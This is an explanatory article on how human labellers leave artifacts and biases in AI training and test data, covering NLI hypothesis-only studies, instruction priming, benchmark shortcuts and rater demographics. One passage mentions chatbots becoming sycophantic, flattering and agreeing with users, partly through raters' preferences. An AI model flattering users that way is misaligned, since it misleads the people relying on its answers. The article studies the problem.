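# Traces that human labellers leave in AI training data, and how they mix with AI-generated data

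## How people make training data, and what counts as an artifact

Companies and researchers who build AI systems pay people to write, label, rate and compare examples, then train or test their models on the results. Papers call these people annotators, raters or crowdworkers; the word labeller covers all of them. Labellers bring their own phrasing, schooling, dialect and opinions, and some of this leaves regular patterns in the data, which a model can learn along with the task. Text and labels from generative models have different patterns. The two kinds now mix because labellers use AI tools in their work and developers use models to produce much of the next round of training data.

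An annotation artifact is a regular pattern in human-made data that comes from how people produced the data and not from the task itself. Knowing what labellers do helps to tell an artifact from a mistake or a difference of opinion.

### Three kinds of labelling work

A chatbot starts out as a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) puts one such collection, the web text in FineWeb, at up to 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with three more questions. The developer therefore trains it further, on demonstrations of good answers and on feedback about its own answers. Labellers are involved mainly at this stage. The result is a post-trained model, the kind that people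 use in ChatGPT or Gemini.

Some labellers write examples, each made up of a prompt (a request that a user might type) and the reply that a good assistant would give. Developers use these pairs for supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to produce the labeller's reply when given the prompt. This training treats the reply's style as part of the right answer along with its substance, including the greeting, the order of the points and the choice of "purchase" over "buy".

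Other workers label material that already exists. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes workers in Kenya who read passages of text and marked sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used their labels to train a detector, which it built into ChatGPT as a filter. Such a detector can also remove text from the training data of later models, so the labels affect even a base model by changing which text it is trained on. Labels can also be numbers. The first-person account *I Work in Hollywood* describes grading a chatbot's replies from 1 to 5 and entering a justification for each grade.

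The remaining job is comparing responses. A labeller reads two or more replies to the same prompt and picks the best one. Developers use the records of these choices, called preference data, to train a reward model, which scores new replies as the labellers would. They then adjust the chatbot so that its replies earn higher scores. This process is called preference training, and a later section gives the formula that turns choices into scores.

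Labellers also do all of these jobs for evaluation, the testing of a model. They write the test questions, mark the correct answers and compare the outputs of rival models. Evaluation may be the most common use of labellers in academic work. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowds, 58 had done so to evaluate model outputs and 38 to train models.

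Since about 2025, companies have also bought large numbers of rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer must contain. A computer can test whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so companies pay professionals to write rubrics for such work. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), developers use rubrics both to teach models and to evaluate their responses. If the writer of a rubric forgot something or rewarded a personal habit, a test produced by the same person or from the same guidelines will not reveal the fault.

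### One prompt, from labeller to model

A feature by the journalist Josh Dzieza, published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who worked on a project run by Mercor, a company that sells training data. Several hundred people on the project wrote questions a user might ask, ideal answers, and detailed lists of criteria for an ideal answer. Each task took hours, and reviewers later checked the results.

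Suppose one of these contractors is a lawyer who is given the prompt "My landlord won't return my deposit. What can I do?" The lawyer writes a careful reply that begins by restating the problem. The lawyer also writes a checklist: give the legal deadline, advise a written demand, and promise no outcome. A reviewer then tidies the wording, which adds a second person's habits to the text.

During supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make each word of the lawyer's reply slightly more probable given the words before it. A single reply barely changes the model. But if several hundred contractors with similar schooling all begin by restating the problem, their examples change the parameters in similar ways, and the model may come to open its replies like that even on subjects no lawyer wrote about.

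The developer then has the model generate two replies to the prompt. Both are correct, but one is a short paragraph and the other is a longer list with headings. A different labeller, who may know nothing about tenancy law, picks the list because it looks thorough. One such choice has little effect, but if thousands of choices favour lists, the reward model will score lists higher, and preference training will make the model produce more of them.

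To evaluate the model, the developer sets aside similar prompts not used in training and has people or another model grade the new replies against checklists. Graders who share the lawyer's habits will give higher marks to replies that show those habits.

In practice, few prompts pass through every stage, and companies order the stages differently. Hohensinner and colleagues point out that one developer may use a dataset for early training while another uses it for fine-tuning.

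### Error, disagreement, labeller effect and artifact

When two labellers give the same passage different labels, the developer needs to know why, because the remedies differ.

Random error is the simplest case. Workers on the Kenyan project told Perrigo that they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift (their employer, the outsourcing firm Sama, said 70). At that pace, someone will occasionally mark a harmless passage as violent by accident. Such mistakes aren't skewed toward any particular label, and a colleague would make them on different passages.

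In the same project, a worker read an explicit story in which a character's consent was absent at first and ambiguous later. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence, and the documents Perrigo saw contain no reply. Two attentive readers could label the story differently without either making a mistake. The developer can set a rule, but in doing so it decides what the category means.

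A labeller effect is a difference in the data, or in a model trained on them, that would vanish or change if other people had done the labelling. Katya's next project at Mercor shows how one could arise. She rated chatbot conversations for appropriate tone, among other things, and many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. If the contractors regularly marked blunt grammar corrections as rude, but language teachers in Kuala Lumpur would have found them helpful, the tone scores would reflect the contractors' own sense of politeness. This disagreement is hypothetical, but only a comparison between groups of raters could rule it out.

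An annotation artifact can arise when workers receive a sentence such as "A man is playing a guitar" and have to write another that contradicts it. The quickest answer is "A man is not playing a guitar." If many workers write this kind of sentence, the word "not" becomes a sign of contradiction in the dataset, although in ordinary English many contradictions lack it and many sentences with "not" contradict nothing. Different workers with the same instructions and pay would probably do the same, in which case the artifact is not a labeller effect. The categories overlap when the working method produces a pattern in only one group of people.

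Developers commonly deal with unreliable labels by collecting several per item and taking the average or the majority. This works very well against random error. Suppose each labeller gets a clear-cut passage wrong one time in ten, independently of the others. A majority vote of three labellers is then wrong about 3 times in 100, and a majority vote of five less than once in 100. Velutharambath and colleagues credit a 2008 study by Snow and colleagues with making crowd labelling popular. The study found that pooled judgements from non-experts could match expert quality on a range of language tasks. Because that finding is about agreement with experts, it would not have revealed a bias that the crowd and the experts shared.

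Averaging labellers' scores does not remove a lean that they all share. A labeller's score for a reply can be written as *q* + *b* + *e*, where *q* is the score the reply deserves under the agreed standard, *b* is the shared lean, and *e* is an individual slip that is zero on average. The mean of *n* scores is *q* + *b* plus the mean of the slips, whose typical size is that of a single slip divided by the square root of *n*. If slips are typically one point on a five-point scale, 100 labellers reduce them to a tenth of a point. A shared lean of 0.3 points stays at 0.3 points however many labellers there are, and the extra labels do some harm because they make the result look more precise.

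Adding readers has a different effect when the disagreement is legitimate. If 60% of careful readers would call the ambiguous story sexual violence, a majority of three randomly chosen readers will choose that label about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 readers about 98% of the time. The label then looks settled, although opinion is as divided as before. A developer who wants to keep a record of that division has to store the proportion of votes for each label, not just the winner.

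The guitar sentence is labelled correctly. "A man is not playing a guitar" contradicts the original, and every additional labeller will confirm the label. Buying more labels won't remove the pattern, because the pattern is in the text.

### Who does the work

Three workforces make training data. Academic researchers mostly use crowd platforms, which are websites where people sign up for small paid tasks. Of the 100 experienced researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues, 53 had used Prolific and 47 had used Amazon Mechanical Turk. Forty-four had noticed answers in their data that seemed to come from a language model.

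Outsourcing firms employ staff who label full time. The best-documented case is Sama's contracts with OpenAI, signed in late 2021 and worth about $200,000. Perrigo reported around three dozen workers in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, with take-home pay of roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour. With about a dozen people labelling each subject, one person's reading of a category could substantially affect Sama's labels. On that project, the workers sorted passages for a detector and did not write replies for ChatGPT to imitate, which is relevant to popular theories about where ChatGPT's vocabulary came from.

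Reporting from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about contracted professionals. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as middlemen that recruit coders, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists for companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网. Business Insider found that a single Mercor project for Meta had some 5,000 labellers at its peak, a figure repeated in Futurism's *Short Changed*. Advertised pay can reach $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Katya was first offered copywriting work at $45 an hour and up, but Longreads describes the work in Dzieza's feature as low-paying and precarious.

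These labellers are well paid, but they are not a cross-section of their professions. Many turned to the work because of layoffs or a poor job market, and they move between projects at short notice. Mercor suspended Katya's writing project two days after she started and soon cancelled it; her next contract was for rating conversations. Any claim about "the labellers" behind a chatbot therefore needs to specify a year and a job. The Kenyan staff of 2021 and the American lawyers of 2026 differ in dialect, schooling, pay and the kind of work they submitted.

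### What developers disclose

Developers publish little about how people make their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their flagship models. Three questions concern labellers: the five largest sources of new human-generated data, the developer's instructions for producing that data, and the workers' pay, location and protections. The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. Part of the fall may come from the scoring, because the team rewrote many of the questions between the two editions. But scores on data were poor in all three editions, including those before the rewrite, according to Stanford CRFM's summary of the project, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

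Even a company with full marks on those three questions would not give researchers enough information to show a labeller effect. Its answers would give the country and pay of the main groups of workers, but not their first language or education, or which person wrote or judged which example. Researchers need those details, or a second group of labellers who repeat the work.

The workers themselves often cannot supply the missing information. Katya's managers referred to the company behind her project only as "the client", and Advisor Perspectives mentions "hefty non-disclosure agreements". OpenAI did not name its outsourcing firms when Perrigo investigated, and he could not establish whether firms other than Sama had labelled data for the same project. Much of what is publicly known comes from leaks. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used internal documents to show that OpenAI has hundreds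 of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations and rating and criticising the replies. Anthropic confirmed to him that it also uses human review. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, but such notices do not identify the reviewers.

### Why a trace matters

A trace can teach a model behaviour that nobody chose. The contractors in Cox's report were training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter users and agree with them. Labellers who mildly preferred agreeable replies could have helped create this habit without any instruction to reward flattery. 凤凰网 describes a related worry in the industry that chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but remained too unreliable for much real work. We would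 expect this if raters could judge fluency more easily than accuracy, but the article is a journalist's account of industry opinion and is not based on an experiment.

Traces also spread the labellers' taste to everyone who uses the model. A few hundred contractors help decide what counts as a good reply for ChatGPT's more than 900 million users. If the contractors prefer formal phrasing or long lists, the resulting replies may irritate a large share of users.

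A trace can inflate test scores when the same writing habit appears in both the training data and the test, because a model can then get the right answer from the habit alone. A system that had learned to answer "contradiction" whenever a sentence contained the word "not" would do well on a test full of sentences like the one about the guitar, and its developers could take the score as proof that it understood the sentences.

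## How writing habits and instructions give away the answer

The guitar sentence follows the format of natural language inference, a standard exercise in language research. A system reads two sentences, a premise that it must accept as true and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. "Entailment" means that the hypothesis must be true, "contradiction" that it must be false, and "neutral" that it could be either.

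The best-known work on annotation artifacts concerns two datasets of this kind, SNLI and its successor, MultiNLI. SNLI has about 570,000 sentence pairs, with premises from photo captions. MultiNLI has about 400,000, with premises from a wider range of texts. For both, crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label.

MultiNLI's 387 workers wrote over a thousand sentences each on average, so they had good reason to reuse formulas. One SNLI premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The entailed hypothesis replaces the details with a vague count: "There are at least three people on a loading dock." The neutral one adds a motive ("to help provide for her family"), and the contradiction adds the word "not". A worker who applies the same formulas to hundreds of premises leaves clues to the label in many hypotheses.

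### Guessing the label without the premise

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) measured how much these clues reveal about the labels. They trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses and their labels, then had it label new hypotheses without the premises. In this kind of test, called a partial-input test, researchers delete the same part of every example, train a new model on what remains, and check its accuracy on test examples with that part missing.

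Without the premise, the task should be impossible, since most sentences could be true of one photo and false of another. Always choosing the most common label would be right about 34% of the time on SNLI and 35% on MultiNLI. The classifier was right 67% of the time on SNLI and 52 to 54% on MultiNLI's two test sets.

To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

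PMI(word, label) = log [ *p*(word, label) / ( *p*(word) × *p*(label) ) ]

Suppose a dataset has 30,000 hypotheses, 10,000 for each label, and "nobody" occurs in 600 of them, including 540 contradictions. Then *p*(word, label) is 540/30,000, or 0.018. The word's overall share is 0.02 and the label's is one third, so we would expect them together by chance in about 0.0067 of the hypotheses. The ratio of the observed share to the expected share is 2.7, and the PMI is its natural logarithm, 0.99. A word spread evenly over the three labels has a ratio of 1 and a PMI of zero.

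The raw formula can overrate rare words. If "zebra" occurs only once in the dataset, in a contradiction, its PMI is 1.10, higher than that of "nobody", although one sentence is hardly evidence of a habit. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count before calculating PMI. The table shows how this changes the scores in the invented example.

| Word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | PMI with contradiction | PMI after adding 100 |
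|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 30 | 30 | 540 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| man | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| zebra | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.01 |

In the real data, negations such as "nobody", "no" and "never" pointed to contradiction. So did "sleeping", which contradicts nearly any activity in a photo, and "cat", probably because many of the photos showed dogs. Neutral hypotheses had more adjectives and superlatives, such as "tall" and "favorite", which add plausible details that the caption neither confirms nor rules out. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) later found in *HypoNLI* that 99.7% of the hypotheses with "Nobody" in SNLI's training data were contradictions, and 91% of those with "vacation" were neutral.

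Even so, no single word explains much of the classifier's success. None of the five words most typical of contradiction in SNLI appeared in more than 3.2% of the contradictions. Workers used many strategies, and some affected length more than vocabulary. Half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens (words and punctuation marks) were neutral, because adding a detail to make a hypothesis neutral also makes it longer. Entailed hypotheses were often short, and 8.8% of them used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. Some workers had apparently just deleted words from the premise.

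### Habits that came from the instructions

Some of these recipes probably came from the instructions. SNLI's instructions gave an example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The entailment was "There are animals outdoors", the neutral sentence had puppies running "to catch a stick", and the contradiction had the pets on a couch. Gururangan and colleagues found that "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most typical of entailment in the dataset, and that purpose clauses like "to catch a stick" were common in neutral hypotheses. They concluded that the example had probably primed the workers. But "outdoors" is also a natural word for describing photos, and nobody had collected a comparison set without the example.

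Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for the same thing in 14 other datasets, mostly of questions and answers. For each dataset, they identified the most common word pattern in the instructions' sample questions and searched for it in the workers' questions. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the sample questions and 60% of the workers' questions. For example, all three sample questions about the duration of events began with "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions, although "for how much time" or "what is the duration of" would have worked as well.

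They also ran the missing comparison on a small scale, asking ten graduate students to write questions from the instructions of two datasets, with or without the samples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the duration questions when the students had seen samples and in 38% when they had not. For the other dataset, "What is the name" appeared in 32% of the questions written with samples and 8% of those written without. Ten students are too few for a precise estimate, but the samples made a large difference in both cases. The 38% also shows how far people converge on one phrasing with no example to copy.

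Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, repeated MultiNLI's procedure with professional annotators in the United States, who wrote 8,500 examples. A model that saw only the hypotheses reached 57.9% on the new data, against 56.8% for a MultiNLI sample of the same size. In the MultiNLI sample, the strongest sign of contradiction was "no" (407 of its 461 uses were in contradictions). In the new data it was "never" (231 of 255), and "no" was much weaker (75 of 116). So the procedure seems to determine how much the hypotheses give away, and the group of writers may influence which words do it. The new premises came from Wikipedia, which could also account for some of the change in vocabulary.

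### Easy and hard examples

A model trained on a dataset with giveaways does not necessarily use them. To investigate, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into Easy ones, which their premise-blind classifier had labelled correctly, and Hard ones, which it had got wrong. They then trained three of the best systems of the time on both sentences, as usual, and scored them on each group. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with MultiNLI results for the test set that matches the training genres.

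| System | SNLI, all | SNLI, Easy | SNLI, Hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, Easy | MultiNLI, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

Newer models narrowed the gap between easy and hard test sets but did not close it. Liu and colleagues made a stricter hard set, in which every telltale phrase in a hypothesis pointed to a wrong label. RoBERTa, a strong 2019 language model, scored 98.9% on their easy set and 75.8% on the hard one.

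Gururangan and colleagues inferred that the systems relied heavily on artifacts. That may be too strong, because an example can be hard for other reasons. A contradiction with no obvious clue may also be subtle, and therefore difficult even for a system that uses both sentences properly.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, avoided this problem by changing the premise and keeping the hypothesis. For example, one SNLI hypothesis has a little girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise put her in a green field, so the label was contradiction. Srikanth and Rudinger moved her to the Sahara, which changed the label to entailment. A model that judged the hypothesis alone would give the same answer for both premises. They edited 300 SNLI examples that were easy for simple models, 50 for each possible change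 of label. RoBERTa gave the new label 76 to 90% of the time for five of the six changes, but only 42% of the time for the change from neutral to entailment.

So RoBERTa did use the premise, but it may also have used the clues. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the method to more tasks and datasets and found that models trained on complete examples may still rely on such clues, depending on the task and the data. *UNMASK* (2026) tested individual cues in MultiNLI on BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, and on a second model. Six cues affected both models' predictions. Word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis had the largest effect, shifting predicted probabilities by 11 to 15 percentage points, and negation in the hypothesis also had an effect. These models apparently both compare the two sentences and use shortcuts, and an accuracy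 score does not show how much they rely on each.

### Recognising individual labellers

Many workers shared the writing habits described so far. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, asked whether models also learn the style of individual labellers (a labeller effect). They used MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). In all three, a few people had written a large share of the examples, and one person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

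They first added an identifier for the labeller who wrote each example to BERT's input. If labellers' habits had nothing to do with the right answers, the identifier would not help. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI and from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, although the last gain was small enough to be due to chance.

A model normally has no such identifier, so Geva and colleagues also tested whether BERT could identify the writer from the text. They trained it to sort each dataset's examples into six categories, one for each of the five most productive labellers and one for everyone else. They measured its performance by F1, which combines the share of a labeller's examples that the model finds with the share of examples it attributes to that labeller correctly, and has a maximum of 1. The F1 scores were 0.76 to 0.91 for CommonsenseQA, 0.8 for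 the most productive OpenBookQA writer, and below 0.5 for all of MultiNLI's top five.

Finally, they split the data so that no labeller had examples in both the training set and the test set. For each dataset they did this with five groups of five less productive labellers, and compared the results with random splits of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five groups, by 12 to 23 points. The size of the largest fall is unreliable because that group wrote only about 44 questions, or 0.8% of the dataset, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall in all five groups. On CommonsenseQA, the differences ranged from a loss of 9.5 points to a gain of 6.5, and results varied too much between runs to show a clear pattern. On MultiNLI, the differences ranged from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 2.5.

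A model may be less accurate on a new labeller's examples because it doesn't know the labeller's style, or because the labeller writes harder questions. To separate these explanations, Geva and colleagues held out all the examples by one productive labeller, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of them into the training set, removing other examples to keep its size the same. Adding a few of the labeller's examples should help a lot if the style is unfamiliar, but make little difference if the questions are just hard. For OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the remaining questions rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, for all of the top labellers, but for MultiNLI it hardly changed.

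This is good evidence that difficulty was not the main cause in the two question sets. It is weaker evidence about phrasing alone, because a person who favours certain phrasings may also return to certain topics or write wrong answers in a characteristic way, and the model would learn all of these from the moved examples. The experiment used only identifiers, so it did not link the habits to schooling or dialect.

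Geva and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI's results differed because the dataset is larger and the work was spread more evenly. Its most productive labeller wrote under 10% of the examples, so a model trains on many styles and a new labeller's style is less likely to be unlike all of them. But MultiNLI still contains traces of its labellers. Most of them seem to have used the same recipes, so a model that learns these from some labellers can apply them to others. Geva and colleagues recommend keeping training and test labellers separate, which is an easy way to detect personal habits but doesn't address habits that the two groups share.

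### Why the giveaways are hard to remove

Gururangan and colleagues explained why deleting examples whose wording reveals the label can fail. If a developer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the remaining sentences with "no" are all neutral or entailed, so the word becomes a clue to those labels instead. Filtering can also discard useful information, such as the fact that a dog is an animal. The researchers preferred to balance the clues across the labels.

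Liu and colleagues trained InferSent, an older inference system, after removing every SNLI training example that contained a phrase that appeared with one label at least 70% of the time. This left 44% of the data. Accuracy on their hard set rose from 58.9% to 61.5%, but accuracy on the full test set fell from 84.5% to 80.9%. Part of that loss came from having less data, since randomly deleting the same amount lowered accuracy on the full test set to 82.8%.

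*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) describes AFLite, an algorithm that repeatedly removes the examples that simple classifiers find most predictable. Models typically scored 15 to 35% lower on SNLI after this filtering. A filtered test is harder, but it can still contain shortcuts. HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, has a filtered version called GoldenSwag, designed to reduce such flaws. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right answer from the choices without seeing the question. It scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag.

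Another approach is to change how people write. In one of the methods that Bowman and colleagues tried, workers edited a pre-filled copy of the premise instead of writing from scratch. Hypothesis-only accuracy dropped from 57.9% to 40.4%, and the link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared, but the data were also less useful for training. The researchers trained RoBERTa on each dataset and then on eight other language tasks. Its average score was 72.2 after the ordinary data and 69.6 after the edited data, compared with 67.3 with neither. An open-ended prompt lets workers fall into habits, but it may also make their sentences varied enough to be useful for training.

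Other ways of collecting examples have not clearly done better. Vania and Chen (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, let a computer propose the sentence pairs so that workers only had to label them, and found no improvement over having workers write. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes a dataset whose writers tried to fool a model with examples that another person would still label correctly. Bowman and colleagues found this dataset no better than the same amount of MultiNLI data for preparing models for other tasks. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that when a language model replaces the workers, its hypotheses also give away their labels.

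A developer can also change the training instead of the data. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) attached a second classifier that was trained to predict the label from the model's internal representation of the hypothesis, and adjusted the model to make that prediction harder. After training on SNLI, the model did better than an ordinary one on 9 of 12 other test sets, but eight of the nine gains were under two points. The method also lowered accuracy on SNLI's Hard examples by 1.75 points.

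It is also hard to know whether a remedy has worked, because a partial-input test can detect only clues in the part of the input it keeps. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. The two words identified the label only in combination. A model given both sentences could therefore score 100% without understanding either, but a partial-input test would miss the problem because a model given only one sentence would have to guess.

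The same thing happens in real data. When Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only version of BERT the last noun of the premise as well, its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", adding the word "camera" led the model to the correct answer, contradiction, apparently because children near cameras in SNLI's captions are usually smiling. A hypothesis-only test would also miss the word overlap that *UNMASK* identified, because detecting overlap requires both the premise and the hypothesis.

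Researchers still treat a dataset as clean when models fail to predict its labels from the hypotheses alone. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only scores of 21 to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. It concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts and requires reasoning over both sentences. The scores are good evidence that the models tested can't learn much about the labels from the hypotheses alone, but they don't show that a model has to reason.

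### Do the shortcuts still matter for large models?

Little has changed for small models trained on these datasets. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that a small model reached 61.6% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone and 89.4% with both sentences. Large models are a different case because developers usually test them on a benchmark without first training them on its examples.

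Answer choices can contain clues that help a model pick the right one without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues showed a model only the choices, and it scored 83% on a two-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 39% on MMLU, a four-choice test with many questions from real exams. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten choices, many of them written by a language model. The model had first trained on thousands of choices from these tests or similar ones. When the researchers only prompted it with the MMLU-Pro choices, without that training, it scored 23%. This is still above the 10% expected from guessing, but it shows that a model may not fully exploit a pattern that is present in the data.

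Large models can also answer correctly without seeing the question by inferring it from the answer choices, which takes some of the knowledge the test is supposed to measure. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 large models only the answer choices from three benchmarks. All of them beat chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a school science test. Their written reasoning included some shallow tricks, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often the models eliminated false statements or tried to reconstruct the missing question. When models tried to reconstruct the question on ARC, their version matched the real one 83% of the time if they answered correctly and 9% of the time if they answered wrongly.

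*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up audit of 12 benchmarks, therefore counted a question as having a shortcut only if models answered it from the choices alone and failed to reconstruct the question. On TruthfulQA, this reduced the share of suspect questions from 83% to 6%. On SocialIQA, which crowd workers wrote, 23% of the questions still had shortcuts. Removing the questions flagged for shortcuts from all the benchmarks did not change the ranking of ten models, but removing badly written questions moved some models by up to two places.

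The 6% may be too low, because a model can reconstruct a question from memory, and the same audit found 47% of the TruthfulQA questions online. Still, the evidence suggests that giveaways in benchmarks now distort comparisons between large models less than the 2018 results suggested. We can conclude much less from it about fine-tuning and preference training, where models learn directly from labellers' work, as the SNLI classifiers did.

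## How background and education shape judgements

Labellers who write sentences show their habits in the wording, while those who only rate or sort existing text can leave traces only in the labels. For example, one group may regularly label comments offensive that another group would consider acceptable. Researchers look for such differences by having many people label the same texts, asking them about characteristics such as age, schooling and politics, and checking whether the answers predict the labels. Most of this research is about offensive or hateful language, on which people disagree a great deal.

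### Differences between groups

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, recruited 1,484 people who matched the US population in sex, age and race. Their dataset, POPQUORN, covers four tasks. In the first, 262 people rated how offensive Reddit comments were. In the second, 506 rated how polite work emails were. In the third, 459 answered questions about a passage by highlighting words in it, and in the fourth, people rewrote emails to sound more polite. Pei and Jurgens used regressions to estimate how far each group differed from a reference group on the same items, after adjusting for the other traits. The table shows some of the results. Ratings ran from 1 to 5 and reading scores from 0 to 1, and an asterisk marks a difference with a p-value below 0.05.

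| Group and reference group | Offensiveness rating | Politeness rating | Reading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | −0.02 | −0.04* | −0.03* |
| Black, compared with Asian | +0.18* | +0.19* | −0.09* |
| White, compared with Asian | −0.10* | +0.06* | −0.06* |
| Aged 60–64, compared with 18–25 | +0.31* | +0.25* | 0.00 |
| College degree, compared with high school | −0.02 | −0.15* | +0.03 |
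| Graduate degree, compared with high school | +0.05 | −0.14* | +0.06* |

Black participants rated the same comments about 0.3 points more offensive than White participants did. Men's and women's ratings hardly differed. Ratings did not rise or fall steadily with age. People in their late twenties and thirties gave lower ratings than the youngest group, and people in their early sixties gave higher ones.

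Some of the published results are probably less statistically significant than their asterisks indicate. The regressions had a term for each comment but none for each rater. A strict person is strict on all 50 comments in a batch, so 50 ratings from one person are much weaker evidence about a group than single ratings from 50 people. If a fifth of the variation left after allowing for the comment comes from differences between raters, the margins of error should be √(1 + 49 × 0.2), or about 3.3, times as large as the published ones. The difference between Black and Asian raters on offensiveness could then be due to chance, but the college graduates' lower politeness ratings would still be statistically significant.

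In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed the POPQUORN offensiveness ratings using a model with a term for each rater and each comment. No rater trait had a reliable effect on its own, either there or in a hate speech dataset with 1,385 labellers, but some combinations did. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. In the hate speech data, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones, so a comparison by age alone would miss both differences. Because the method tests up to 5,264 possible predictors at once, it is designed to shrink weak effects towards zero, so a trait that drops out may still have a small effect.

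Beliefs predict ratings better than demographic categories do. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 American crowd workers rate 15 posts, five of them prejudiced against Black people, and then fill in questionnaires about their attitudes. Workers who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs rated these five posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), and so did conservatives (−0.44). Workers who thought hate speech harmful rated them as more racist (0.53). Squaring the correlations shows that racist beliefs account for about 33% of the variation in ratings and politics for 19%. The difference between men and women, about a third of a standard deviation, accounts for only 3%.

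Beliefs are linked to ratings partly because the scale and the ratings measure nearly the same opinion. The scale measures whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and someone who denies it will naturally see less racism in a post. But a developer who wants to know whose judgement a label represents will still learn more from such a questionnaire than from a worker's age and gender.

Maurer and colleagues found something similar in D3CODE, a dataset of toxicity ratings by 4,309 people in several countries. They split the raters at random into two equal groups with similar backgrounds and analysed each separately. The moral value that raters placed on protecting others from harm was the only personal trait with a reliable effect of its own in both groups. About half of all the effects appeared in both groups. A finding about how Egyptian raters judge abusive words, for example, can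 therefore disappear when a developer recruits more Egyptians of the same ages and incomes.

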